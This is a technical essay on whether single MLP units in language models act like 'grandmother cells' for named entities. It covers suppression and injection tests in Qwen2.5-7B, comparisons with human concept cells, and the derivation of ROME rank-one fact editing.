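In Qwen2.5-7B, a single unit strongly affects whether the model can recall facts about Barack Obama. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, the model lost most of its recall of him, while its recall of Donald Trump hardly changed. They found similar units for many other names, and activating one could make the model answer a question as if the name were in the prompt. But they found a unit that passed their tests for only about half of the people they tried, and the effects were much weaker in models from other developers.

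### From single facts to single names

In 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed that a model's recall of a fact depends on a few "knowledge neurons". They gave BERT, an early language model from Google, several wordings of one fact with the answer blanked out, and looked for MLP units that contributed to the right answer for every wording. Suppressing those units made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

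Niu and colleagues disputed the idea that knowledge neurons store knowledge in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used the same kind of search to find units for grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. Editing these units changed the model's grammar much as editing knowledge neurons changed its facts. They concluded that MLP weights hold complex patterns of language use that don't amount to knowledge.

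Dai and colleagues tested different wordings of the same fact. Yona and colleagues look for units they call entity cells, using prompts that contain the same name but cover different topics, so a unit that responds only to Obama's marriage should score badly. A version of Niu and colleagues' objection still applies, because a unit that responds to the word "Obama" may not represent the man.

### Choosing a unit for each name

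The study covers 200 popular entries from PopQA, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database. Of these, 48 are people, 82 are places, six are organizations and 64 are other things, mostly titles of films and other works. The entries classed as people include Will Smith and Queen Victoria, but also gods such as Thor and bare first names such as Paul.

Yona and colleagues put each name into short prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP unit at the last token of the name. They then gave each unit a stability score $S$:

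$$z(x) = \frac{a(x)-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on prompt $x$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation on 399 generic prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. A unit scores high if its activation is far from its usual level and consistent across prompts about the same name. The highest-scoring unit becomes the candidate for that name.

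The study used only two prompts per name, so the score can favor a weak unit that responds almost identically to both. A unit with $z$ values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A unit with values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores $3.01^2/0.01 \approx 906$, although its response is less than a third as strong. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that so few prompts can make the results for individual names unstable. The score also doesn't compare Obama with anyone else. A unit that responded equally to every president could rank first for all of them, so evidence of selectivity has to come from the later tests.

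In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top units were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The two exceptions were for the titles *Power* and *Saw*. This fits the evidence that early layers combine the tokens of a name. The score probably favors early layers too, because attention there has had less opportunity to mix words like "origin" into the vector at the name, so activations should vary less between prompts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same score picked units from a wider and generally deeper range of layers in four models from other families.

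### Suppressing the Obama unit

The candidate for Obama was unit 10,941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues measured what the model could recall without it using the log-probability of the first token of the correct answer. They scaled this so that 1 is the model's normal score and 0 is its average score when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. When they multiplied the unit's activation by −3, the score for Obama fell to 0.123, while the score for Trump was 0.996.

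On a logarithmic scale, a score of 0.123 can mean an almost complete loss. Suppose the model normally gives "Michelle" a 50% probability as the name of Obama's wife, but only 0.5% when the question is about a stranger. A score of 0.123 then corresponds to a probability of $0.005 \times 100^{0.123}$, or about 0.9%.

However, multiplying a unit's activation by −3 is a much stronger change than switching the unit off. Switching it off removes its usual output, $av$, while multiplying by −3 makes it add $-3av$, a change four times as large that can cancel what other units contribute. If three other units each added $av$, switching this one off would leave three quarters of the total, but multiplying it by −3 would leave nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the unit can block recall of Obama. Setting the activation to zero would test whether the model needs the unit in normal use.

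Yona and colleagues then applied the test to all 200 candidates, and 131 passed. To pass, a unit had to be in an early layer, and suppressing it had to impair recall of the matched name without making the model's output collapse. Units for people passed less often (26 of 48) than units for everything else (105 of 152). Without the five gods and five bare first names on the list of people, 18 of 38 passed. The units for George Washington, Muhammad Ali and Elizabeth II were among those that failed, so fame doesn't guarantee a usable unit.

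The Trump comparison is important because suppressing a unit can impair recall even if the unit carries no information about the particular subject. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units that helped a small Qwen model choose between two possible capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had no effect. But replacing the 12 units' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the units were necessary but told the model nothing about a particular country. If the Obama unit worked like that, suppressing it should have hurt recall of Trump too.

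One other president is still a small sample for comparison. Tigges and colleagues describe in an appendix a unit that Goodfire's researchers found in another Qwen model, which responds mostly to Colorado but in rare cases to tornadoes. A test with a handful of comparison names would almost certainly miss a second function like that.

### Activating a unit without the name

For the reverse test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the model's internal vector at X to an average over many entities, then changed one unit's activation to

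$$m + \alpha(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the unit's average activation over entities, $v$ is now its typical activation for Obama, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. At $\alpha = 1$, the unit is exactly as active as it would normally be for Obama. They tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity.

An injection counted as successful if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Even with the real names in place, the model met this standard for only 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test. On those 109, injecting the matching unit succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% each for a unit matched to a different entity and for the average vector alone. One unit was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using the five top-ranked units raised this only to 42.

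Picking the best of nine strengths inflates the success rate, but luck can't account for most of it. If each strength had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed about $1 - 0.982^9 \approx 15\%$ of the time. Letting the strength vary is also reasonable. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, changed the activations of units in attention layers to make models perform tasks such as translating from English to French. The effect of a change was not proportional to its size, and the best size differed substantially between units. Unlike Yona and colleagues, they chose their interventions using one half of the examples and tested them on the other. For Obama, researchers could similarly choose the strength using one question about him and test it on another.

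The scoring is lenient in a different way. "New" would count as a correct answer for someone born in New York, even if the model was about to write "New Jersey". The injected unit might also raise the probability of many words associated with a name, whatever the question. If a Paris unit did this, "France" could appear in the top five answers to a question about the city's country even if the model hadn't retrieved that fact. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that such priming could affect the results. The evidence would be more convincing if the same Obama unit, at the same strength, led the model to produce "Michelle" when asked about his spouse and "Hawaii" when asked about his birthplace.

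The average vector also matters because it already resembles the vector for a typical entity. The injected unit only has to turn it into the vector for a specific one. Yona and colleagues state that they did not reconstruct an entity from one unit alone.

### Giving Obama a different wife

The case study that the first section introduced changes one answer without changing any weights. Yona and colleagues added a learned vector $\delta$ at the last token of Obama's name, in the same layer as his unit, and adjusted it to minimize

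$$L = \lambda_a L_a + \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_2 \lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first term is small when the model answers the four prompts about his spouse with the new wife's name. The second is small when the model still answers the six prompts about other facts correctly, and the third keeps $\delta$ small. The $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

This method uses the unit only to choose a layer. The vector $\delta$ can change thousands of numbers at once, so we learn little from it about what one unit can do. The reported result also comes from the same ten prompts used to train $\delta$, so it doesn't show whether the change holds for other wordings.

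### A person or the last word of a name?

Several results suggest that the units respond to more than one spelling. The search found the same top unit for most variants of Obama's name, including misspellings. It also found one unit for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and one for "Paris" written in different scripts. If a unit only detected a particular token, the search should not have found it for these different forms.

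But some units don't distinguish between entities with related names. In the full list from Yona and colleagues, three pairs share a top unit:

| Pair | Result of the suppression test |
|---|---|
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Troy passed, Helen of Troy failed |
| Japan and the Empire of Japan | Both passed |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, a football club | Both passed |

In every pair, the two names end with the same word, and the search recorded activations at the end of the name. The simplest explanation is that these units respond to "Troy", "Japan" and "Madrid" wherever the words appear. This fits the Paris results if a unit can respond to a word's meaning in many languages without distinguishing a city from a person or club named after it. Passing the test also doesn't establish that a unit belongs to one entity, since the Madrid unit passed for two.

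Michelle Obama would therefore be a more informative comparison than Trump, because she shares her husband's last name. If suppressing the Obama unit also impaired recall of her, an editor could not use the unit to change only what the model recalls about Barack Obama.

### Weaker effects in other models

Ordinary instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, barely changes the units. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top unit as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 units passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, also had its top units mostly in early layers, but their effects were weaker. Suppressing its Obama unit separated Obama less cleanly from Trump, so Yona and colleagues illustrated the effect with London and Paris instead.

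The other families gave much weaker results. In the table, injection counts as successful if it restored at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and beat both no injection and using a wrong unit by a set margin.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
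| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In these four other models, the search found exactly the same unit for only 30% to 50% of the alternative spellings, acronyms and translations. OLMo did best on injection, but its Obama unit was less selective, because suppressing it also affected the comparison entity.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the data Qwen2.5 learned from may explain the difference. The method may also suit some models better than others, because it looks for one unit at a time and could easily miss a group of moderately active units that identify Obama together. The failure to find an effective unit in Llama is consistent with both explanations. Anyone using the method on a new model would have to test it there first.

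### Known and unknown names

A model can also fail to answer a question because it treats the name as unfamiliar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that distinguish entities, such as people and films, that a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Changing activations along these directions could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown entities when it would normally have refused.

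The researchers trained the autoencoders on the base model, so the chat model apparently reused a signal that predated its chat training. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, which is the last of the three steps in factual recall. A model could therefore retrieve facts about a person when it processes the name and still fail to use them in the answer.

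In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it said it couldn't identify him. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names that suppress them. Jordan's name activates the familiar-name features, which allows the model to answer. When the researchers intervened on these features so that the model treated Batkin as familiar, it made up a sport for him.

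The same mechanism can cause errors without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he hadn't written. Lindsey and colleagues think his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't recall his papers.

These features respond to familiar names in general, so changing them everywhere would affect far more than one person. They also suggest another explanation for the apparent amnesia about Obama. His unit might signal to later layers only that the name is familiar, and suppressing it might make the model process his name as an unfamiliar one. The results for Trump make a general familiarity signal unlikely, but the unit could still signal that Obama's name in particular is familiar. The injection results count against that, because a familiarity signal might lead the model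 to name somebody as the spouse of X, but it wouldn't favor Michelle.

### One access point, many units behind it

Shone and Dunlap found that many units usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, which seems to conflict with the Obama result. They added that those units mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls the fact through several paths. But Shone and Dunlap started from single facts, while Yona and colleagues started from names and used a much stronger intervention than switching a unit off. Some of Shone and Dunlap's evidence also comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where only five units passed the injection test.

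A unit's effect also depends on its layer. Shone and Dunlap's "John" unit, which adds the name for two unrelated Johns, is in layer 28 of Llama's 32, close to the final output. A unit this late can help produce the same word for many unrelated facts. The Obama unit is in layer 2, where the model is still identifying the person in the prompt.

A single early unit can determine whether a model retrieves facts that depend on many later units. Suppose the early unit adds an Obama direction to the residual stream, and 20 later units each detect that direction and add 0.5 to the score of "Michelle". Switching off one of the 20 lowers the total from 10 to 9.5, which probably doesn't change the answer. Switching off the early unit removes the input to all 20. Injecting the Obama direction at X would activate them again, although the early unit itself contains nothing about Michelle.

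If every fact about Obama depended on one early unit, as in the example, a search over the whole model should show that changing this unit alone is enough to break any of them. In the results from Shone and Dunlap, many facts need more changes, possibly because other parts of the model also identify the person. If half of the Obama direction came from elsewhere, switching off the early unit would leave the later units with a weaker input that might still be enough. Multiplying the early unit by −3 would overwhelm the other sources.

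Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found independent evidence for this kind of backup in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process an entity's representation before the model can produce a given attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these layers were often not adjacent, and retrieval was redundant.

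Yavuz found redundancy even within small groups of units. The experiment followed up a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 units made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that require two steps, such as going from the film to its main character and from him to the villain. Copying the activations of 12 units from the first step alone made the models favor the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In one, "German" became "Beethoven". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident.

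A model may have other ways to reach an answer even when changing one set of units alters it. For Obama, the most useful next experiment would be to set his unit to zero and then search for the smallest set of changes that breaks each fact about him. If zeroing the unit were enough to break them all, the unit would be a bottleneck for questions that include his name.

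## How closely model units resemble human concept cells

Yona and colleagues named their entity cells by analogy with the grandmother cell, and they describe their results as broadly consistent with the grandmother cell hypothesis. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who discovered the Aniston neuron, don't think it is a grandmother cell. It makes more sense to compare entity cells with what recordings show about concept cells. The entity cells in the table are from Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence is strongest.

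| Criterion | Concept cells | Units in models | Why the comparison is unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Respond to 1–3% of about 100 pictures | Suppressing the Obama unit spared Trump | Both tests leave out almost everyone |
| Invariance | Pictures, written names and spoken names | Entity cells: spellings, acronyms and scripts. CLIP units: pictures and written names | Qwen2.5-7B takes only text |
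| Number per person | Probably tens of thousands to millions | One is often enough to restore a fact | A count of responses against a test of effects |
| Sharing | More between associated people | Top units shared by names with the same last word | The search kept one top unit per name |
| Context | Mostly the same response in different stories | Similar activation in different prompts | The search selects units for this |
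| Place in the sequence | After visual recognition | Layers 0 to 5 of 28 | A text model has no visual stages |
| Learning | New associations within hours | Fixed after training | Brains keep learning during the experiment |
| Causal evidence | None for single cells | Suppression and injection | Only possible in models so far |

CLIP's person units resemble concept cells more closely in their invariance than language-model units do, because they respond to both a face and a printed name. Concept cells also respond when the person is neither shown nor named. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite a recent study in which neurons that respond to one individual became active again when a pronoun referred to that individual. An equivalent test for a language model would record the Obama unit at "he" in "Obama said he would run", but Yona and colleagues recorded it only at the end of his name. If the unit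 is inactive at "he", it probably detects mentions of his name, while other units represent whom the text is about.

### What a few neurons reveal about the rest

Brain researchers work with very small samples. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, for example, uses 721 neurons from 24 patients, or about 30 each. Suppose that exactly one of the billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to each person. If researchers recorded 30 random neurons and showed the patient 100 people, the expected number of responses would be

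$$30 \times 100 \times \frac{1}{10^9} = 0.000003$$

or one response in about 330,000 sessions. Since researchers find responses in most sessions, each person must activate a very large number of neurons.

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) analyzed published counts that allow a better estimate. Of 1,194 hippocampal neurons (including multi-units), each tested on about 97 pictures, 1,019 responded to none, 113 to exactly one and 62 to more than one. In total, there were 304 responses from about 116,000 pairings of a neuron with a picture, or 0.26%. If the same rate holds for all one billion neurons, about 2.6 million respond to each picture.

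However, neurons differ widely from this average. If every neuron responded to 0.26% of pictures, about 235 should have responded to exactly one picture and only 32 to more than one. Magyar and Collins got a much better fit by assuming two groups, with 6% of the neurons responding to 2.6% of pictures and the other 94% responding to only 0.1%. Nearly nine in ten of the neurons that responded to exactly one picture would then belong to the larger group. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron in that group would respond to between 10 and 30 of them, far fewer than the 50 to 150 that Waydo and colleagues calculated by assuming a single rate.

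Even these neurons are probably not grandmother cells. Magyar and Collins think people store far more than 30,000 concepts, perhaps a million if remembered pictures and events count. They also point out that a picture can activate several concepts at once, since a photograph of Aniston may remind the patient of an episode of *Friends*. The fraction of pictures that activate a neuron is then

$$\text{fraction} = \frac{\text{concepts active at once} \times \text{concepts per neuron}}{\text{total concepts}}$$

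After correction for multi-units (recordings that mix signals from several neurons), a neuron in the larger group responds to about 0.06% of pictures. If there are a million concepts and each picture activates 20 of them, each neuron responds to about 30 concepts (0.0006 × 1,000,000 / 20). A neuron could be dedicated to one concept only if each picture activated about 600 concepts.

We don't have a similar count for Qwen, because Yona and colleagues ranked units without reporting how many respond to each name. If the proportion matched the 0.23% often quoted for the brain, about 1,200 of the model's 530,000 units would respond to Obama. That would be compatible with the injection results, because one early unit could activate many later ones.

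### What a search through every unit can find by chance

Researchers can examine every unit in a model instead of estimating from a sample, but a search that large will turn up some units that look selective by chance. Suppose a model reads 100 names and we look for units that are more active for Obama than for any of the other 99. If activations had nothing to do with identity, each unit would have a 1 in 100 chance of passing, so about 5,300 of the 530,000 units would pass. Even with 10,000 names, about 53 would.

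The stability score that Yona and colleagues used is particularly vulnerable because it relies on two prompts per name. If a unit's two $z$ values were independent random draws from a standard normal distribution, the chance of a score above some large number $s$ would be

$$P(S > s) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}\, s}$$

because the two values sometimes land almost exactly on top of each other, which makes the denominator of the score tiny. Among 530,000 units, about three would score above 100,000 by luck. A unit with strong responses of 10 and 12 scores only 121.

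Real activations aren't independent in this way, which creates another problem. In the first layers, the vector at "Obama" still depends mostly on the token, so many units should give similar values there after "The origin of Barack" and "The role of Barack", even in an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking for this by running the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper cites cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

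The best evidence that entity cells are not chance findings is that the search finds the same unit for different forms of a name. A randomly chosen unit would have about a 1 in 530,000 chance of also ranking first for another form of the name. "FBI" and the agency's full name share a top unit despite having no words in common, which would be unlikely in an untrained network. Mismatched units also failed the injection test, which is further evidence against chance. But none of this shows that the units are selective, because one unit can rank first for several people.

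Brain researchers face a milder version of the problem. Testing 30 neurons with 100 pictures gives 3,000 neuron-picture pairs, some of which will look like responses by chance. Showing new pictures of the same person afterward helps identify these chance results, as testing new spellings does for model units.

### Who shares a unit with whom

In *When shared concept cells support associations*, Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues (2021) start from an estimate that two associated concepts share 4% to 5% of their neurons in the brain, compared with less than 1% for unrelated ones. They simulated a network in which the neurons for a concept keep one another active, and varied the overlap between two concepts. With one group of settings, activating either concept always activated the other once they shared more than 22% of their neurons, so the network could no longer recall them separately. With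 stronger competition between neurons, the two concepts could be active together only if they shared about 5% or more, and they merged at 50%. The thresholds depend on the settings, but the overlap in the brain seems large enough to link the representations of two people without merging them.

Entity cells show a different pattern. The 200 names form 19,900 pairs, so if each name's top unit were random, we would expect about $19{,}900/530{,}000 \approx 0.04$ pairs to share one. Three pairs do, and in each pair the two names end in the same word. George VI and his daughter Elizabeth II have different top units, as do New York and New York City.

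This doesn't rule out sharing among lower-ranked units. A fairer comparison would count how many of the 1,000 units most selective for Barack Obama are also among the top 1,000 for Michelle Obama, and how many are among the top 1,000 for Lionel Messi. CLIP's Trump unit also responds, though more weakly, to Mike Pence, so it already looks more like a concept cell in this respect.

### Position, purpose and learning

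Entity cells and concept cells both seem to respond around the time the system identifies the person, before it retrieves most of the details. Entity cells are near the start of a language model while concept cells are near the end of visual processing, but this difference may not matter much, because a model that reads a name doesn't have to recognize a face first.

Model units and concept cells seem to differ more in purpose. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that concept cells support episodic memory (memory of particular events) by linking things that have no logical connection, such as a friend and the café where you met. General knowledge, such as the fact that Aniston is an actress, depends more on the anterior (front) part of the temporal lobe. People with semantic dementia, which damages that area, lose their knowledge of concepts, but their memory for events is relatively preserved.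 H.M. had roughly the opposite pattern, with poor memory for events but relatively preserved knowledge of concepts.

Suppressing the Obama unit makes Qwen lose general knowledge about Obama, such as his wife's name. In this respect, suppressing the unit resembles damage to the anterior temporal lobe more than the loss of concept cells. Researchers have recorded few single neurons in that lobe, so there is little data for the most relevant comparison.

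Concept cells can also change quickly. When patients learned to associate a picture that activated a neuron with one that didn't, some neurons began responding to both. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, the new response was as fast as the original in about half of these cases. This suggests the neuron itself had changed. If the second picture had only reminded the patient of the first, the response should have come later, as it did when Bausch and colleagues had patients compare two pictures. A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it can link two people mentioned in a conversation only through its activations. Yona and colleagues studied finished models, so their results don't show how many times a person must be mentioned in training before an entity cell forms.

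The causal evidence from humans and models also runs in different directions. Patients could activate a neuron by thinking of a person, but nobody has activated the neuron to see whether the patient then thinks of that person. Injection is the equivalent of this second experiment in models.

### Why highly selective units are possible

Two random directions in a space with $n$ dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) uses this to explain how a simple neuron can be very selective. If the neuron's weights point in the direction of one stimulus, other stimuli have little effect on it, and a single threshold is enough to filter them out.

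Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2021), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, worked out how this could arise through learning. Their simulated neurons start with random weights. Whenever a stimulus makes a neuron fire, its weights move toward that stimulus. After learning, the chance that a neuron responds to only one of $L$ stimuli is roughly

$$\Phi(\delta\sqrt{n})^{L-1}$$

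where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ is the number of inputs to the neuron, and $\delta$ is a number that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With 400 stimuli and the settings from one of their simulations, the formula gives less than 2% for neurons with 10 inputs and more than 99% for neurons with 30. Real neurons typically have thousands.

The calculation assumes that the stimuli are random and unrelated, which isn't true of people. With 30 inputs, a neuron in the model would also respond to any stimulus whose cosine similarity to its preferred stimulus is above about 0.86, and two people who look alike or appear in the same shows might well be that similar. The model has many more neurons than stimuli, so clusters of neurons learn the same stimulus. The model therefore explains selective neurons without implying that only one neuron represents each person.

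Invariance requires a second layer of neurons. Calvo Tapia and colleagues trained one to recognize 12 musical notes from 48 sound waves, so that each neuron responded to a note wherever in its cycle the wave began. The number of inputs a neuron needs grows with the cube of the number of stimuli it has to group together, unless its learning settings also change. They suggest that an overloaded neuron starts to include wrong stimuli, and that this may be why the Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow. A learned association explains that response better, because Kudrow was Aniston's co-star in Friends and an overloaded neuron would presumably make mistakes at random.

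### Why a unit for everyone is unlikely

Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a network with more features than units can't have a separate unit for each feature. If Qwen can recognize a million people, places and things, its 530,000 units aren't enough, even if they were all used for this purpose. A shared code avoids this limit as long as few features are present at once. The $d/\log n$ limit from the first section applies to random combinations of features. For the code to be guaranteed to work for every combination, the number of features present has to stay on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of units. With about 19,000 units in a layer, $\sqrt{d}$ is roughly 140. This is only a rough scale, but it is far more people than a typical page mentions. A local code should also generalize less well, because a new person would share no units with similar people already represented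 in the network.

Energy use also counts against local codes in the brain. Magyar and Collins cite calculations that neurons transmit information most efficiently when each is active for a few percent of stimuli, far more often than a grandmother cell would be.

These arguments rule out a separate unit for every person, but a network could still have units for a few hundred celebrities. It could also use both kinds of code, with the residual stream representing Obama as one of many nearly perpendicular directions and an MLP unit responding selectively to that direction, as the simulated neuron does to its stimulus.

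The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended local codes as biologically plausible in 2009. By the definition Roy quotes, each unit in a local code represents one familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other. Roy adds the practical advantage that other parts of the brain can use one cell's output without interpreting a whole pattern again. Plaut and McClelland, and separately Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, replied to Bowers in 2010, rejecting the idea of local codes. Barwich objects that showing something is possible is weak evidence that it exists.

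The Aniston neuron's response to Kudrow doesn't refute Bowers's definition, because Kudrow may simply have reminded the patient of Aniston. Recordings alone can't show whether the neuron also helps represent Kudrow, so in patients the case against local codes rests mainly on the sampling argument. In a model, researchers can suppress a unit and test whether recall of other things is impaired. Suppressing the Madrid unit impaired recall of both the city and Atlético de Madrid, so that unit doesn't meet the definition. The published comparison with Trump is too narrow to show whether the Obama unit does.

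### Which similarities are real

Both brains and models contain units that respond consistently to a person or thing across different ways of presenting it, and chance can't explain this. The resemblance is strongest for CLIP, whose units respond to a person's face, their name, and people associated with them. Entity cells in language models have only been shown to respond consistently across different ways of writing a name.

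The idea that one cell stands for one person comes largely from the name "grandmother cell". It is probably wrong for concept cells and remains unproven for entity cells. The idea that both act as pointers to information stored elsewhere is more promising, but the only causal evidence for it comes from the models. In the models, entity cells point to general knowledge, whereas concept cells seem to matter most for remembering events. Findings about the Aniston neuron therefore give little reason to expect that changing one unit in a language model will change the information it has about one person.

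## Changing one fact about a person in a model's weights

Researchers can change a language model's answer about one person by editing the weights of a single MLP layer. The best-known method, ROME, treats the layer as a lookup table that maps a name to facts about the person. Its edits nearly always change the answer to the tested question, but they can also shift the layer's output for other people whose names produce similar activations. Because edits in many places in the network can override a fact, a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored it.

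### An MLP layer as a lookup table

Each MLP layer ends with a weight matrix $W$, whose columns are the output vectors of the layer's units. If $k$ is the list of the units' activations at the end of Obama's name, the layer adds

$$v = Wk$$

to the residual stream. (Here $v$ is the output of the whole layer, while in earlier sections it was the output of one unit.) In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) call $k$ a key and $v$ a value. The key identifies the person, and the value is what the layer contributes about him. Geva and others had proposed in 2021 that each unit is a separate entry in the table. Meng and colleagues use the whole pattern of activations as the key instead, so their method doesn't need a dedicated Obama unit.

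A single matrix can store many such pairs. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ returns every value exactly, because $k_i^\top k_j = 0$ for any two different people. But a layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has units. With more people than that, the keys can't all be perpendicular, and $W$ can only approximate the values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already found the matrix that minimizes the total squared error $\sum_i \lVert Wk_i - v_i\rVert^2$. This is a simplification, since training optimizes a model to predict text, not to store pairs of vectors.

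In "Barack Obama's wife is", the name comes before "wife", so the key is the same whatever words follow the name. The single value stored under that key therefore has to supply his wife, his birthplace and his party. An editor who replaces the value to give him a different wife has to keep everything else in it intact.

### Causal tracing

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues measured which internal vectors carry a fact to the answer. Their procedure, causal tracing, compares three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

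1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save the vector at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the name's tokens. The model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one later vector with its saved version, then let the model continue from there.

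If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored vector carries information that the model can use to recall the fact. Repeating the third step for every position and layer shows where that information is.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

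They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring one layer at a time made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the end of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored a vector in a low layer while keeping the MLP outputs at that position as they had been in the corrupted run. The benefit of restoring the lowest layers disappeared, so those vectors help only because MLP layers above them process the name. This fits the earlier evidence that MLP layers add a person's attributes at the last token of the name.

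Individual results vary a lot around these averages. When the prompt asked where Madame de Montesson died, the answer seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame", so it may have been a guess based on her being French. Results also vary with wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 12, 16 or 20 of one model, depending on how the sentence was phrased.

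### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. Suppose the editor already has Obama's key $k$ and a new value $v$ that would make the model name a different wife. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns exactly $v$ for $k$ and otherwise fits the existing pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k = v$$

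The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the existing keys and values. The matrix $C = KK^\top$, which is proportional to the covariance of the keys without subtracting their mean, describes how much the keys use each direction. If $W$ was already the best fit, it satisfies $WC = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, which here is a vector, gives $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ leaves

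$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The constraint $\hat W k = v$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the full edit is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The factor $v - Wk$ is the change that the editor wants in Obama's value. The factor $(C^{-1}k)^\top$ determines who else receives that change. For another person with key $k'$, the layer's output moves by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

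The researchers can't list every key the model learned in training, but the formula needs only $C$, which they estimate by running Wikipedia text through the model.

### When two people's keys overlap

Suppose a layer has two units and $C$ is the identity matrix. Obama's key is (1, 0) and another person's is (0.6, 0.8). The fraction in the last formula is then $0.6/1$, so the other person's output shifts by 60% of the edit. If the edit lowers the score of "Michelle" by 2 and raises the score of a new name by 2 for Obama, it shifts each score by 1.2 in the same direction for the other person. Whether this changes any answer about that person depends on how far ahead the right answer's score was before the edit.

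A better $C$ can prevent this. If the researchers compute $C$ from just these two keys, $C^{-1}k$ becomes (1, −0.75), and the other person's output changes by $0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0$. But the new $C$ shifts the output for a third person, with the key (0, 1), by −0.75 times the edit, and the first edit would not have affected that person. If the other people's keys span every available direction, no choice of $C$ can leave all of their outputs unchanged.

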